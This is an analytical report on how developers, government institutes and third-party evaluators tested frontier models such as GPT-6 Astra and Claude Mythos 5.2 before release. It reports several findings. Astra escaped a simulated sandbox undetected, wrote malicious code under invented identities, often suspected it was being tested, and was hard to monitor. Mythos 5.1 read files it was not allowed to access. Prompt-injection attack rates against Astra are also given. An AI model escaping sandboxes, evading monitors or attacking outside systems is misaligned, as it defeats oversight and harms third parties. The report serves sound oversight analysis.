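| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Hidden instructions that hijack an agent | Not stated | Version with safeguards on | Attacks worked 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
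| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | Automation of AI research | Observations dated 23 September, 47 days before release | Early version through an interface, plus information from Anthropic | Clearly better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks; probably unable to automate AI research fully |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | UK AISI | Sandbox escapes, ease of monitoring | Not stated by UK AISI | Version with safeguards off | Escaped a weak simulated sandbox unnoticed in about one in six runs |

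When OpenAI presented the outside results on Astra, it did not mention changing the model or postponing the launch because of them. It may have made changes without reporting them there. In 2025, the public learned of many fixes only months later, when OpenAI and Anthropic published posts about them.

It is also hard for a company to give outside testers both a near-final model and plenty of time without delaying the launch. Anthropic had almost seven weeks to keep working on Mythos 5.2 after METR recorded its observations, so customers may have received a somewhat different model. Apollo tested a version of Astra close to the final one but had only three days.

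### How GPT-6 Astra reached the market

OpenAI itself made the first decisions about Astra, starting with whether its own staff could use the model safely. The company had already tightened its controls on training and testing after the Hugging Face incident in July. It then concluded that the model might reach "Critical" cyber ability under its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary rules it uses for severe risks. OpenAI encrypted the model's snapshots, monitored all of the model's work with software tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before wider internal use. It paused projects that did not yet meet these requirements.

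The company's staff then measured the model against the company's own thresholds. A model can reach the Critical cyber level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help. Automated tests were of limited use here. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by exploiting another that it remembered from training.

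OpenAI's experts therefore gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system and let it work with up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it but offered no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a build of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to break into the official version. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to gain greater control of the operating system.

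Irregular's results were less alarming. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical rating therefore depended largely on OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the stricter rating, which obliged it to add safeguards. But a less candid company could have withheld the internal result, and the outside test alone might not have exposed the omission.

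OpenAI tested Astra for two levels of biological danger. Astra exceeded the company's thresholds on three of four tests of whether it could help a novice create a known threat, so OpenAI rated it "High". It stayed below the thresholds on all four tests of whether it could help an expert create a new threat. OpenAI said it was difficult to set a threshold for three of the four expert tests, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested a version of Astra without refusals. That version gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on a test of evading biosecurity screening, though SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the method would work in practice.

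OpenAI and its outside testers differed most on alignment, meaning whether the model does what people intend. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with both models, and serious warnings fell from 73 with Sol to 34 with Astra. In another test, the company gave the models nearly impossible hacking tasks with a tempting but forbidden system nearby. Sol attacked that system 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

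UK AISI ran a test closer to its own July incident, simulating hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes wrote malicious code for outside projects and invented identities to get it accepted. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies.

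UK AISI also reported that Astra carried out such attacks more often than Sol. OpenAI left that result out of its summary of the institute's key findings, perhaps because the institute had not finished comparing the models. Both sets of results can be correct, since a model may leave a decoy alone and still misjudge a different situation, but "better aligned" is too broad a conclusion to draw from them.

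OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. UK AISI found that Astra followed instructions about what to put in its written reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. In long cyber simulations, the interface failed to supply up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that the institute hoped to use for monitoring. The institute did not have time to finish testing how well people could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent.

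OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that its better alignment mattered more. Apollo's results offer only weak support for that argument. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given how often Astra suspected a test and how little time Apollo had, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI had tried to allow for this problem in its own coding simulation by excluding every case in which either model mentioned a test, and Astra still produced about 57% fewer serious warnings than the other model. That check is useful, but it can exclude only cases in which a model writes down its suspicion, and OpenAI had found that Astra writes down less.

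Outside testers supplied evidence, but OpenAI made the final decision. The company prepared a confidential report on its safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leaders decided that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch on 3 September. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the card's warnings about how far its alignment tests could be trusted. Readers should have had those warnings at launch.

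### Who covers which risks

Developers do most of the testing. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and said that outside findings contributed to its risk ratings and launch decisions. One outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox and read files it was not supposed to access. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and disclosed it.

Developers also decide which results count as dangerous. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create new biological weapons.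 Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what score would have changed the decision.

A company can also revise its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to its thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. Companies sometimes need to make such updates because old tests become too easy and early definitions prove vague. But an outside tester can't hold a company to a limit that the company may redefine before the next model.

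Governments are supposed to concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, where their secret knowledge is most useful. But in the results published that autumn, third-party evaluators tested Astra's biology and hacking skills, while UK AISI studied how Astra and Mythos 5.2 behaved and how easily people could monitor them. One reason is that UK AISI had stopped its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. It also keeps much of its work on weapons secret, so the public record probably understates what governments do in that area.

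Governments also influence company tests by building testing software that companies use. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that a developer ran its cyber tests in Inspect, which UK AISI built. Using the same software makes it easier for a government to repeat a company's test, even if the company never gives it access to an unreleased model.

Third-party evaluators do much of the remaining testing. Apollo looks for deception, Gray Swan tries to hijack agents, and METR studies whether models can speed up AI research. If they can, a company that uses them for research could improve its models faster than outsiders can test them.

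METR's work shows how far such testers still depend on the developer. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access through an interface and tested the model on five tasks. It did not try to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and less on its own tests. METR took no payment for either evaluation and approved the final text of both summaries, but Anthropic could review and edit them.

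### What outsiders rarely test

The largest gap concerns models that a company uses internally before release or never releases. Staff may give such a model access to source code, computing power and the company's other models, so a fault could do serious damage even if no customer has used the model. This internal use is already substantial. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes engineers using the models before launch to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

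OpenAI and Anthropic both run their own reviews of models before wide internal use. Outsiders have begun to examine the subject too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. A review that relies on a company's own report can find weak arguments more easily than false or missing facts.

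METR got much closer to the evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The models it considered included an early version of Mythos 5.2. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. That is a legitimate concern, and METR was at least allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and affected its conclusions. Still, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

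According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI had made Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. He thought this should have put Mythos 5.2 over the company's threshold for accelerating AI research, but Anthropic decided that it did not. The dispute is partly about how to interpret the evidence, but only Anthropic's interpretation affects the release.

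OpenAI has disclosed less outside work on this risk. The company itself ran all five tests in its assessment of whether Astra could speed up AI research. In one, the model had to find real bugs in OpenAI's experiments. It scored 78.05%, below the company's threshold for High ability.

After the August report that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked in a letter how Meta's safety controls on internal models differed from those on public ones. The office also asked which outside systems the model could have reached and whether they included critical infrastructure. Government testers could answer such questions before an incident if they had regular access to internal models.

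Chemical weapons also get less attention than their place in official lists suggests. OpenAI focuses its testing on biology because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the biology results to rate chemical risk as well. This saves time, but it could understate the chemical risk of a model that is much better at chemistry than at virology.

Products that a company builds after the launch are another weak point of pre-release testing. On 29 September OpenAI added a section to the Astra card on "dots", always-on agents powered by that model. An agent that is always running and has access to a person's accounts has more opportunities to do harm than a model answering test questions. Testers who had three days with Astra in August or September could not have determined how safe such a product would be.

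### Google, Meta and xAI

There is less on record about the other large American developers, and Google's record is the most contradictory. Google gave Britain early access before its rivals did, but it has repeatedly been slow to explain who tested its models.

By early April 2025, Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, Google's term for a system card. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had gone through internal tests before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google's head of product for Gemini said the card was missing because the release was experimental, according to a timeline by PauseAI, the campaign group behind the British lawmakers' letter that August. Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about UK AISI's role.

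Google published a card on 16 April, when it released a preview that PauseAI considered essentially the same model. The card did not mention outside testing. Twelve days later Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but gave no details. The lawmakers had good grounds to complain about secrecy, but their evidence showed only that Google would not discuss whether UK AISI had access, not that UK AISI had been denied it.

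In January 2026, British ministers declined to say which developers had given UK AISI access. By July, the AI minister was willing to name Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, so commercial secrecy had evidently not required ministers to withhold every name. Naming the companies that cooperate also puts some pressure on the rest.

Google now explains its own risk assessments in more detail. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and includes exploratory work on misalignment. But Mowshowitz criticised Google for still not naming Gemini 3's outside testers. He suggested that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts on release day and publish their full findings later. This would be almost no burden on Google and would let readers judge whether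 the testers were competent and independent.

Meta has published long reports on its Muse Spark models. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), its own safety and security teams concluded that its safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to "acceptable levels" for release in the Meta AI app. Meta later let outside software developers build Muse Spark 1.1 into their own products. Meta was not among the five AI developers with announced American testing agreements in May, and the British minister did not name it in July. It may still have given officials access privately, but the public has no government finding to compare with Meta's conclusions.

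xAI signed one of the May agreements. A month earlier, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) had described the company's tests for malicious use and loss of control. The company also tested the model's abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, following a risk framework that it had written itself. The agreement could have added an independent check, but the American centre stopped publishing most of its assessments in June. The public therefore cannot tell whether the agreement has changed anything about how xAI releases its models.

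Researchers can compare the companies' documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research organisation Simula, compares Anthropic's card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable they are. Such comparisons can expose vague reporting, but Simula did not test the models, so someone with access still has to check whether the reported results are right.

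### Chinese models after their release

Government testers don't need an agreement with the developer to examine a Chinese open-weight model such as DeepSeek R1 or GLM-5.2. They can run it on their own computers, study its internal workings, train it to stop refusing, and repeat a test as often as they like. The developer cannot set a deadline, monitor the questions, or edit the report. In these respects, the testers have better access than UK AISI or Apollo had to GPT-6 Astra.

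They also get that access too late to prevent a release. The American centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out at least two weeks after the model's launch. By then, anyone who wanted the model could have kept a copy. A government can still warn businesses about a dangerous model or keep it out of its own offices.

Testing without the developer's help has other drawbacks. Testers do not get the internal documents that helped them find flaws in American safeguards in 2025, and they may not know how the developer trained the model or the results of its own tests. Their findings apply to the downloadable files but may not apply to the developer's online service, which may have extra filters. If a Chinese company keeps a model on its own servers, foreign officials can test only the public product, and each question they send may reveal to the company what worries them.

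Pre-release tests of American models can make up for some of the lost time. The American centre judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. If that gap is typical, a thorough test of a leading closed model gives governments a few months to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities without restrictions.
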